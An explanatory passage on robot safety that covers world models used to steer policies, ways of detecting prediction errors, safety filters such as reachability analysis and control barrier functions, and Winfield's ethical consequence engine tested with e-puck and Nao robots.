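Many robots already have a policy trained on human demonstrations, which can usually propose several ways to do a task but doesn't reliably pick the right one. A world model can predict the outcome of each proposal, and another network can then choose among those outcomes. Researchers call this policy steering. It resembles the consequence engine more closely than the searches above do, because it tests a short list of actions.

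*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called FOREWARN. In one task, a robot arm had to serve a cup of water to a guest, so it needed to hold the cup by the handle and keep its fingers out of the water. From 100 demonstrations, its policy had learned both this grip and one that put its fingers in the water. FOREWARN sampled 100 plans from the policy and merged similar ones until six remained. A world model predicted the next 64 steps of each plan, or about four seconds. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then described each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". The vision-language model then used the six descriptions and the instruction to choose a plan.

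The researchers trained the world model on 300 recordings per task, including the policy's failures, so that it could also predict what bad plans would lead to. Over 20 trials per task, steering raised the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent for the cup, from 20 to 70 per cent for a bag of crisps, and from 10 to 70 per cent for moving a fork to a bowl. A simpler network that labelled each prediction a success or failure did equally well on these instructions. But when the researchers added to the instructions that oil covered the cup's handle, FOREWARN still succeeded in 80 per cent of trials by choosing the rim, while the simpler network never succeeded.

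Each decision took 3.7 seconds. The world model took 0.1 seconds of this, and the vision-language model used the rest to write and compare descriptions. These descriptions were correct for 82 per cent of predicted outcomes and 85 per cent of real outcomes. Without the world model, the vision-language model correctly described the result of a plan only 37 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, correctly described 52 per cent of real outcomes, so the researchers' additional training on robot recordings also helped.

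*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) used no recordings from the place where the robot would work. The system compares 13 candidate actions, five proposed by a policy and eight simple movements such as raising or opening the gripper. A world model predicts the images each action would produce, and another network uses them to estimate how much progress the action would make towards the instruction. On objects that the policy hadn't seen in training, the success rate rose from 23.75 to 66.25 per cent over 80 trials. The simple movements never succeeded alone, but they helped when the gripper was near an object and none of the policy's proposals brought it closer. Each decision took about 13 seconds, roughly one per candidate, which Cui and colleagues expect to shorten considerably by testing the candidates in parallel.

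Very short rollouts help little here because the predicted images all look alike. Several systems therefore alternate between the policy and the world model to produce longer rollouts. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), the policy proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts the camera images at the end of the series, and the policy uses those images to propose the next series. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) does this with a world model that also uses touch, and a vision-language model ranks the predicted images.

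FOREWARN always chooses one of its six plans, even if all of them are bad. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the policy has proposed at least one good plan. In the follow-up, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the vision-language model can also output "none". But these systems evaluate how well a plan carries out an instruction, so they may fail to detect a danger that the instruction doesn't mention.

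### How learned models fail

A learned model can predict a future that looks plausible but is physically impossible. The wheeled robot that told corridors from dead ends used an early, very simple learned model. Schenck and colleagues had fitted it to about 13,000 recorded changes in the camera image. When the robot simulated driving forward, distant obstacles moved away and grew larger at the same time. Schenck and colleagues could see the mistake because the model described each obstacle with only three numbers, and they corrected it by checking an obstacle's width against its position. In a generated video, an engineer has to look for similar contradictions, such as an object that changes size or moves before anything touches it. The engineer can't see them in an encoded prediction unless another network turns it back into an image.

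A model can also learn the wrong physics from its training data. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, examined a widely used simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They found that the original program had applied its friction setting to the wrong part of the simulation, so there was no friction between the pusher and the block in any of the training data. A model trained on that data would learn to predict frictionless contact between them.

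V-JEPA 2-AC has a related weakness. It has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the arm's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well in all their experiments. Even then, in one test the model gave its best score to a movement in the right direction but only half the correct length.

Small errors also build up when a model uses its own predictions as input. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the model multiplies any error already in its input by L. After T steps, the total error can reach

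ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

Over 16 steps, the error can reach 16ε if L is 1, or 87ε if L is 1.2. Because of this buildup, success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, DINO-WM, a step-by-step planner, succeeded at pushing the block in 84 per cent of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, but in only 17 per cent when it was 75 steps away. Adding a high-level model raised the second figure to 61 per cent. Prediction errors don't explain the whole drop in success, because longer tasks are also harder to search, but the researchers measured those errors separately. The low-level model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, while the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

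A learned model may be wrong without warning in situations outside its training data. Many of these models predict only one future, so a prediction for a new kind of object looks as definite as one for a familiar cup. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes a version that can represent several possible futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

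Searching for a good action makes all these errors more dangerous because the search favours actions that the model overrates. If a model badly overrates one action in a thousand, a robot that tests 30 actions will probably not test any of the overrated ones. A search that tests 8,000 will find about eight, and it will then concentrate on similar actions because those eight scored so well. An engineer can recognise this problem when longer searches keep improving the predicted score but not the real result. Fast-JEPA always keeps its initial plan among the candidates, so its search can't make the predicted score worse, but Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee better results in reality.

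Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the search close to the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC considers only movements of up to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in its recordings. The hierarchical planner limits its compressed movements to the range that occurred in training. Policy steering leaves the search fewer errors to exploit because it compares only the few plans that a trained policy proposes.

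### Detecting when the model is wrong

One common check on a learned model is to train several models on the same task, starting from different random settings, and compare their predictions. The models should agree where training data were plentiful, but their predictions tend to diverge where data were sparse and each model has to extrapolate. In Bongard's robot, disagreement among the self-models correlated moderately with their error (0.43).

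Engineers use this disagreement in several ways. Khan and Šiljak describe a method called MOPO that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from an action's score, so that

adjusted score = predicted score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how cautious the robot is. Another method, MOReL, ends a rollout with a penalty as soon as the models disagree too much. Both make it less attractive to exploit errors in the model, provided that disagreement reveals those errors.

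Khan and Šiljak tested this assumption with three models of the block-pushing task. They trained another network to read the block's position from the encoded predictions, so they could measure errors as real distances. They then changed the simulated world partway through a run and compared each measure with its value in an identical run without the change. In the table, surprise is the difference between the predicted encoded image and the one that followed.

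| Change | Error in block position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions became much worse but closer to one another. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of these runs, less than its normal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The figures for the shove are from the moment it happened, before the models had received any image of it. Two steps later, when the displaced block was clearly visible, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal value. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

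The models did not react because none of them used the block's response to earlier pushes, which is the only sign that the floor has become slippery. Adding more models of the same design would therefore not help. Khan and Šiljak discovered this by altering the models' inputs. The models used the block's position, but they had to work out its motion from images, whereas they received the pusher's speed as numbers. The experiment covered one simulated task, and the three models had much less training than the original, but the original did not use the block's response either.

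Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. When the models predicted one step ahead, it ranked easy and difficult predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but over a long rollout its ranking became little better than chance. Khan and Šiljak cite a possible explanation from Berger and colleagues, who studied a different type of world model. In those models, long rollouts drifted back towards familiar situations, where the predictions agreed with one another but no longer matched reality.

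Surprise rose after all three changes. To use it as an alarm, an engineer can record the model's errors during normal operation and set a threshold that those errors seldom exceed. With 200 recorded errors, for example, setting the threshold at the 191st smallest gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, as long as conditions stay similar. Khan and Šiljak describe work by Cao and Bansal that applies this approach, called conformal inference, to the errors of encoded predictions. A robot that detects a problem this way can slow down, plan again or ask for help. But it can measure surprise only after it has moved, so each movement has to be small enough that a mistake does no harm.

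## Filtering out unsafe actions

Predictions make a robot safer only if it has a rule for acting on them. The consequence engine used a very simple rule in the corridor experiment, and the robot seldom came too close to the others. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the robot will always have a safe action left. Control engineers have developed other tests that do guarantee this, under assumptions about the model and the people nearby.

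### The scoring rule

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum and colleagues gave each destination on the corridor grid a task value s. It rose towards the far end and fell slightly away from the centre line. The engine simulated the drive to each destination and scored it as follows:

score = s, if every other robot stays at least 0.22 m away throughout the rollout;

score = s − 100 × s_max, if any other robot comes closer.

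Here s_max is the largest task value of any destination. The robot chooses the action with the highest score. The penalty is so large that a dangerous action can't outscore a safe one. The rule ignores walls, which the robot avoids with its infrared sensors. Blum and colleagues kept the rule simple so they could follow each decision and find mistakes.

In an invented example, the largest task value is 10, so the penalty is 1,000 points. The robot has four options, and the table shows how close another robot would come with each, first with the left side of the corridor clear and then with another robot blocking it.

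| Destination | Task value | Closest robot, left clear | Score | Closest robot, left blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far end, centre | 10 | 0.09 m | −990 | 0.09 m | −990 |
| Far end, left | 9 | 0.26 m | 9 | 0.15 m | −991 |
| Halfway, centre | 6 | 0.12 m | −994 | 0.12 m | −994 |
| Present position | 1 | 0.30 m | 1 | 0.21 m | −999 |

The robot goes left if that side is clear. If it is blocked, the rule shows the same weakness as in the earlier example, because the robot picks the action with the highest task value and comes within 9 cm of another robot, although it could have kept 21 cm away by staying where it was. Its infrared avoidance would probably still prevent a collision, but the rule itself has no fallback.

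Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe soft constraints as the usual way to grade the penalty so that it increases with the size of the violation. If the rule also subtracted 100 points for every missing centimetre, staying put would score −1,099 and driving down the centre −2,290. Blum and colleagues also suggest keeping separate values for the safety of the robot, of other robots and of people.

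### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues placed the robot at one end of a 1 m wide corridor, with its goal 2 m away. The five proxy humans started at random positions ahead of it, at least 0.3 m apart and facing in random directions. Each drove straight at its own fixed speed and turned away from walls and other robots. In the baseline condition, the robot used only infrared avoidance, so it drove straight towards the goal and swerved only when something was within a few centimetres.

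The researchers ran each condition 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation. They chose at random which of the six real e-pucks would play which part, so that differences between individual robots wouldn't distort the comparison. They counted the robot as in danger whenever another robot was within 0.22 m. The averages were:

| | Real, baseline | Real, engine | Simulated, baseline | Simulated, engine |
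|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

Slower runs explain only a small part of the improvement. The real baseline robot was in danger for about 5 seconds per run, which would still be 16 per cent of a 31.6-second run. With the engine, the robot was in danger for only about 0.6 seconds.

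The engine did better in simulation because the same simulator produced both its predictions and the events it was predicting. The real robots faced a reality gap, a mismatch between the simulator and the physical world, and spent about six times as much time in danger.

Later summaries are more favourable than these figures. In a Robohub post with the same title as the paper, *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), Winfield wrote that danger fell to "a mean value of zero" for "a relatively small cost" in time and distance. The mean was above zero even in simulation. The paper's text reports increases of about 50 per cent in time and 30 per cent in distance, which are close to the averages of the real and simulated results. On the real robots alone, the engine increased time by 61 per cent and distance by 37 per cent.

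The choice of baseline also makes the engine look better. The baseline robot wasn't programmed to stay 22 cm away from other robots, and its sensors couldn't detect them at that distance. Its 25 per cent therefore mostly reflects how crowded the corridor was. Blum and colleagues note that this figure rises almost in proportion to the safety distance. A robot with the engine stays safe until the distance is too large for it to fit between the others, which in a preliminary study happened just above 0.2 m. The 22 cm used in the test is therefore close to the distance at which the difference between the two robots' results should be largest.

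The robot with the engine also had better information, because motion capture gave it the positions of all the other robots. A fairer comparison would be with a robot that uses the same positions to steer away from any robot within about 30 cm, without simulating anything. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from simulation rather than better information. The experiment also doesn't show a reduction in collisions, because infrared avoidance already prevented them in the baseline.

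### Making sure that a safe action remains

The scoring rule only checks whether anything bad happens before the horizon, so a robot can pass the check and still be certain to crash. Suppose a delivery robot driving at 1 m per second can brake at no more than 1 m per second squared, so it needs at least 0.5 m to stop. If a rollout ends with the robot 0.4 m from a wall and still driving toward it at 1 m per second, the rollout contains no collision, but the robot can no longer avoid one. An action that breaks no rule now can still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

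The consequence engine usually escapes this problem by simulating everything again half a second later, but this isn't guaranteed to work. Control engineers get a guarantee by finding an invariant set, a set of states in which the robot always has at least one action that keeps it inside the set. If no state in the set is a failure and the robot starts inside it, the robot can stay safe indefinitely. Schoellig and colleagues compare three kinds of safety filter that use such a set but find it in different ways.

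Reachability analysis computes the largest one. The engineer defines a margin ℓ(x) for each state x, such as the distance to the wall, which becomes negative in a failure. The value V of a state then satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) },

where f is the model that predicts the next state after a command u. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from then on if it always chooses the best command. For the delivery robot, at distance d from the wall and speed v, it is

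V = d − v²/2.

At 0.8 m from the wall and full speed, V is 0.3, because a robot that brakes at once will stop 0.3 m short of the wall. At 0.4 m and the same speed, V is −0.1 and no command can prevent a collision. The filter passes the controller's command if V will still be positive afterwards. Otherwise it applies the safest command, which here is full braking.

Once the engineer has V, the filter needs almost no computing. Finding V takes much more, because the standard method calculates it at every point of a grid covering all possible states. With 100 points per dimension, a robot whose state consists of three numbers needs a million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion.

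A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function b(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the robot to have a command at every moment that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to approach. In a version with separate time steps, the rule might be that b can shrink by at most a tenth per step. A margin of 1 m could then fall to 0.9 m and 0.81 m, but never to zero. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted.

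The delivery robot can use b = d − v²/2 as its barrier function. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and is 0.8 m from the wall at full speed, so b is 0.3. After the next step, b must be at least 0.27. Driving on at full speed would reduce it to 0.2, so the filter makes the robot brake at about 0.7 m/s². This intervention is earlier and gentler than that of the reachability filter, which would let the robot drive on and brake as hard as possible a few steps later.

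Finding a valid b is difficult. It must depend on speed as well as distance to the wall, because with distance alone, a robot 0.1 m away at full speed has no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers who have computed V can use it as b, while a function designed by hand usually covers only part of the safe set. Ames and colleagues prove that, with a valid b, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the robot in the set. If noise pushes the robot out, the same condition brings it back.

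### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter never computes the whole safe set. At each decision it looks for one way out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that receives the controller's command u_des and searches for a sequence of N commands that minimises

‖u₀ − u_des‖,

subject to three conditions. The states have to follow the model, every state and command has to respect the limits, and the last state has to lie in a terminal set where the robot already knows how to remain safe. The terminal set can be small and simple, such as standing still away from obstacles.

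If a backup plan can start with u_des, the robot carries out the command unchanged. If not, it carries out the nearest command that can start a backup plan. If the filter finds no plan at all, the robot continues with the plan it found last time, a fallback that the corridor robot's scoring rule lacks.

For the delivery robot, the backup plan is to brake to a stop. When the robot is 0.8 m from the wall, another tenth of a second at full speed would leave 0.7 m, which is enough room to stop, so the filter allows the command. At 0.55 m, it would leave only 0.45 m, which is too little. The filter then makes the robot brake, and it stops within 5 cm of the wall.

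Model predictive shielding simplifies this further by simulating the proposed action followed by one fixed backup, such as braking, instead of searching for a plan. If the backup works in simulation, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the backup immediately. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews this method and two related ones, backup control barrier functions and gatekeeper.

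A consequence engine could use the same test with few changes. The simulated robot would stop after the first half second of each candidate action, and the engine would count the action as safe only if both the action and the stop were clear. If every candidate failed, the robot would carry out the stop it had tested in the previous cycle. The engine could still use its 10-second rollouts to choose a good route, and use the shorter test to decide which actions to allow.

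Stopping isn't always a safe backup, however. Pedestrians may walk into a stopped robot, and *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that spills a hot drink by braking abruptly and one that loses its balance by freezing in mid-movement.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | An action passes if | Main computing effort | Usual treatment of other agents |
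|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | nobody comes too close before the horizon | rollouts at each decision | one predicted path each |
| Reachability analysis | V stays positive | a grid of states, in advance | worst movement within set limits |
| Control barrier function | b doesn't shrink too fast | finding b, in advance | an allowance in the condition |
| Predictive safety filter | a safe backup plan remains | a search at each decision | extra margins around the plan |

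In their simplest form, all three guarantees hold only if the model is exact and nothing unexpected happens. Robust versions add a disturbance, which can represent model errors or another agent's movements, and require the condition to hold for every disturbance within fixed limits. Reachability analysis then becomes a game in which the robot chooses its best command and the other agent chooses the worst possible response.

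This works well for gusts of wind, but people are harder to handle. Suppose a person may walk towards the delivery robot at up to 1 m per second. The robot takes a second to stop, so it needs 1.5 m of clearance instead of 0.5 m. Even then, the person can keep walking and bump into the stationary robot, so no distance is safe in the worst case. The engineer has to assume limits on what the person might do, or count only the collisions that happen while the robot is moving. If those limits still allow a wide range of movement, the filter may stop the robot from passing anyone in a corridor, which brings back the freezing robot problem.

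Some designs relax the limits as the robot becomes more certain about what a person will do. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which presents a filter for a human racing driver, criticises these designs for not clearly defining the conditions under which they work, and says this often leads to more failures. The consequence engine goes further by testing each action against a single prediction for each agent. This lets the robot pass through gaps that a worst-case filter would reject, but only because the engine has no protection against a wrong prediction.

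Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method allows for errors in the model by surrounding each backup plan with a tube that widens over time and contains the real path with a chosen probability. The filter tightens the limits by the width of the tube. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warned that even minor deviations from the model can leave the filter without a plan. They added a second calculation with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to where the original filter works.

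The filter also depends on the rest of the robot. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the filter needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's situation, corrective actions the robot can carry out, and a fallback if the optimisation fails. It also needs rules for handing control back, or the robot may switch rapidly between its task and its backup.

### Hazards that are hard to write as distances

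An engineer can use distance to measure how close a robot is to a collision, but there is no simple formula for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling. A spill can also become unavoidable before it is visible. If a robot yanks an open bag upwards by the closed end, the sweets will fall out even if the robot stops immediately.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the formula with examples. They trained a world model on recordings of a robot arm, then labelled the camera images in which a failure had already happened. A classifier trained on these labels learned a margin ℓ(z) for each encoded image z. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, inside the world model to estimate V and learn a policy that steers away from failures. Reinforcement learning replaced the grid,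 which would be impossible for a state made up of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

While the robot works, the filter predicts the encoded image that would follow the proposed action. If V is above a small threshold, the action passes. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The researchers first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a filter that received the car's exact position. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

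In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed run, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier registered the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36 to 20 per cent, and the arm lifted the green block in all the others.

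The researchers then tested the filter on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They gave the arm a bad policy, which had been trained with the bag sealed and had learned to lift it by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one Skittle fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

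The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the world model wrongly predicted that they would move the same way. They say the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong. The proof behind reachability analysis applies only to an exact solution with a correct model.

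*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) addresses errors in the world model. Its filter uses recent surprise, the gap between predicted and actual encodings, to estimate how wrong the current prediction might be. It then evaluates an action by the lowest V within that margin of error, so it becomes more cautious after a series of surprises.

### From blocking actions to correcting them

A filter that takes over at the last moment can prevent an accident but ruin the task. When the Franka arm had to pick up a bag without spilling its contents, the switching filter prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct the movement rather than take over, using V as a barrier function.

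They found two obstacles. First, people had labelled each image only as safe or failed, so the learned margin jumped from one to the other, and almost all actions looked equally safe until it was too late for a small correction. Second, they had trained V mainly on the safety policy's cautious movements, so it was unreliable for the movements the task required. They then used the same labels to train a classifier whose output changed more gradually, and included movements from the task policy when training V. On the real arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38 to 80 per cent.

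An engineer also has to retrain the original filter for every new hazard. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can instead show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid. The researchers tested this on an arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to instructions in words, such as not to disturb certain objects. When an AI model judges which of two images is safer, it also has to count indirect contact as a violation, such as when the arm pushes a harmless object into a forbidden one.

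### When the robot can't see the danger

A filter can't avoid a hazard that doesn't show up in its data. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

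The researchers then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter used only the ordinary camera but lifted the pan every time. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it couldn't detect how hot the wax was, so it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model could recognise a spill afterwards, but for more than half of the movements that caused one, it had put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

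Kim and colleagues corrected for this with conformal calibration. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold at which the filter would let through about 12 per cent of movements that cause spills. In new trials, both filters let through 14 per cent. But the camera-only filter, which had less information, reached this level only by blocking any movement with a predicted risk above 2 per cent. When the bottle was empty, it allowed 18 per cent of the harmless pours, compared with 60 per cent for the filter with touch.

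### How many safe actions a filter refuses

The same problem appears when a camera can see the hazard but the encoder discards that information. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a planner pushing a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. They counted an action as unsafe if the ball touched anything during the push or while braking afterwards, so a safe action left braking as a working backup.

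The researchers compared three filters. The first used the planner's own world model, trained without safety labels. The second used a version of that model also trained to predict those labels. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The first two filters rejected 30 and 32 per cent of safe actions, and the third rejected 16 per cent.

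To find out why, they created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the encoding did not preserve it, since the world model had learned to predict the ball's movements without it. The filter with the separate encoder told the scenes apart in 86 per cent of the pairs.

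The difference affected how well the planner worked:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns cover only runs in which the goal was reachable. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts, but it hit walls more often than with the other two filters.

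Calibration also concealed a weakness in the filter on the planner's world model. The filter accepted 1.8 per cent of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but 15.3 per cent when the block was the hazard. Most of the unsafe actions in the calibration data involved walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position, so the average stayed low. An engineer who calibrates a filter on many harmless encounters with furniture and a few with children could get the same result, so the error rate needs checking separately for each kind of hazard. The 2 per cent limit also applies only to actions like those in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random pushes and have not yet extended the limit to pushes chosen by a planner.

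## Adding an ethical rule

A safety filter checks what the robot itself is about to do. If a person near the robot is walking towards a hole, the robot can pass every test in the previous section by standing still, because it hits nobody. To make the robot step in, an engineer needs a rule that also scores what happens to the person and sets whose outcome matters more. Winfield and colleagues added such a rule to the consequence engine in 2014.

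### A person walking towards a hole

In their example, a robot and a person are near a hole deep enough to injure either of them, and the person is about to walk into it. The robot simulates each of its four possible actions and rates the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision rates 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
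|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

A robot that considered only itself would go left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues put a rule about the person first:

```
if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does:
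    allow the actions that are safe for the robot
otherwise:
    allow the actions that are least dangerous for the person
```

Here the danger to the person varies, so the second branch applies. The lowest value in that column is 4, so the robot drives into the person's path. The robot could have stayed completely safe, but it chooses a mild collision for both of them because the person would otherwise fall.

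The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from his science-fiction stories, under which a robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. When the robot bumps into someone to keep them out of a hole, it compromises on the first half of the law to satisfy the second.

As written, the rule can allow an action that endangers the robot without making the person any safer. Suppose the person stands safely to the robot's right, so that only "ahead right" would bump into them. The danger to the person is then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because the values differ, the second branch applies again, and it allows all three actions with a 0, including the one that takes the robot into the hole. An engineer can fix this by comparing the danger to the robot whenever several actions are equally good for the person.

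### Three trials with e-pucks

The researchers tested the idea in an arena measuring 2.2 m by 1.8 m, with a virtual hole 60 cm square. They gave each destination on the robot's grid a basic value, which was higher closer to the robot's goal. When a rollout showed another robot in danger, a second, stronger function raised the value of destinations near that robot. The second function wasn't strictly necessary, but it made the robot react much faster.

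In the first trial, the robot was alone, and the hole lay between it and its goal. The basic values alone would have led it straight in, but the engine penalised every destination that ended in a fall, so the robot drove round the hole every time.

The second trial added a proxy human heading for the hole. The robot set off as before, but once its rollouts showed the proxy human falling in, it left its route and drove across the proxy human's path. The proxy human's infrared sensors detected the robot, and its obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. In one typical run, the robot intercepted the proxy human after 5.6 seconds and reached its goal after 14.8 seconds. The robot succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't say how many there were. As in Bremner and colleagues' trial, the rescue worked only because the proxy human avoided obstacles.

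In the third trial, two proxy humans started at equal distances from the hole and headed towards it. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. These percentages correspond to 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none.

### Why the robot dithered

When two rescues were equally urgent, the engine had no basis for choosing between them. In one run the robot tried to save both proxy humans at once, missed both and then turned back towards its goal. The engine also repeatedly re-evaluates its options from scratch, so setting off towards one proxy human doesn't commit the robot to saving it.

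The robot succeeded as often as it did because of noise. The proxy humans never started at exactly the same time or place, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. The robot then went to that one, and if it had enough time, it saved the other as well.

The researchers later repeated the dilemma with Nao humanoid robots. Winfield reports that in three of five trials the robot first moved towards one proxy human and then switched to the other. He calls it "pathologically indecisive" and puts this down partly to the constant re-evaluation.

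Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two proxy humans because they thought it needed ethical grounds, not just engineering ones. But deciding whom to save is a different problem from failing to stick to a decision. A robot that picked one at random and kept going would treat both equally. Since the tested robot saved a lone proxy human every time, one that stuck to its choice would probably save at least one of two far more often than 58 per cent of the time.

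### A humanoid that follows Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield extended the rule to all three of Asimov's laws. Under the second law, a robot must obey people unless this would break the first, and under the third it must protect itself unless this would break either of the others. They used two Naos, one of which acted as a proxy human, in an arena with two small tables, A and B, and designated one table as dangerous. The proxy human could give an order by saying "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", which the other robot recognized using speech recognition.

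For each candidate action, the robot predicted where both would end up and converted each one's distance d from the danger into a safety score:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

The score rises from 0.08 at the dangerous table to 0.5 at 0.25 m away and almost 1 at 1 m. The number 10 sets how steeply it rises. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both settings arbitrarily and say that other values gave similar results. They counted the person as safe if the score was above 0.75, which means more than about 0.36 m from the table.

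The desirability D of an action combines three values. I_h is the person's safety, I_e is the robot's, and O is 1 if the action obeys an order, −1 if it disobeys one and 0 if there is no order:

D = I_e + 0.75 × O, if I_h is above 0.75;

D = I_h, if I_h is 0.75 or less.

When the person is safe, the robot weighs its own safety against obedience. When the person is in danger, it considers only the person.

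The researchers ran four experiments with the same code, changing only the goals, the orders and the location of the danger. The scores below follow from the formula if any person or robot that reaches the dangerous table ends 0 m from it and any other stays at least 1 m away.

| Experiment | If the robot carries on | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It walks to the dangerous table | 0.08 | It goes to the safe table | 1.00 |
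| Obedience | It walks to the dangerous table, as ordered | 0.83 | It disobeys and stays safe | 0.25 |
| Human safety | The person reaches the danger | 0.08 | It intercepts the person | 1.00 |
| Human safety against an order | It obeys, and the person reaches the danger | 0.08 | It disobeys and intercepts the person | 0.25 |

The real robot did what the higher score in each row predicts. It protected itself when nothing else was at stake, walked into danger when ordered to, and left its route to stop the proxy human even when ordered to go elsewhere. Once the proxy human had stopped and was out of danger, the robot went on to its original destination.

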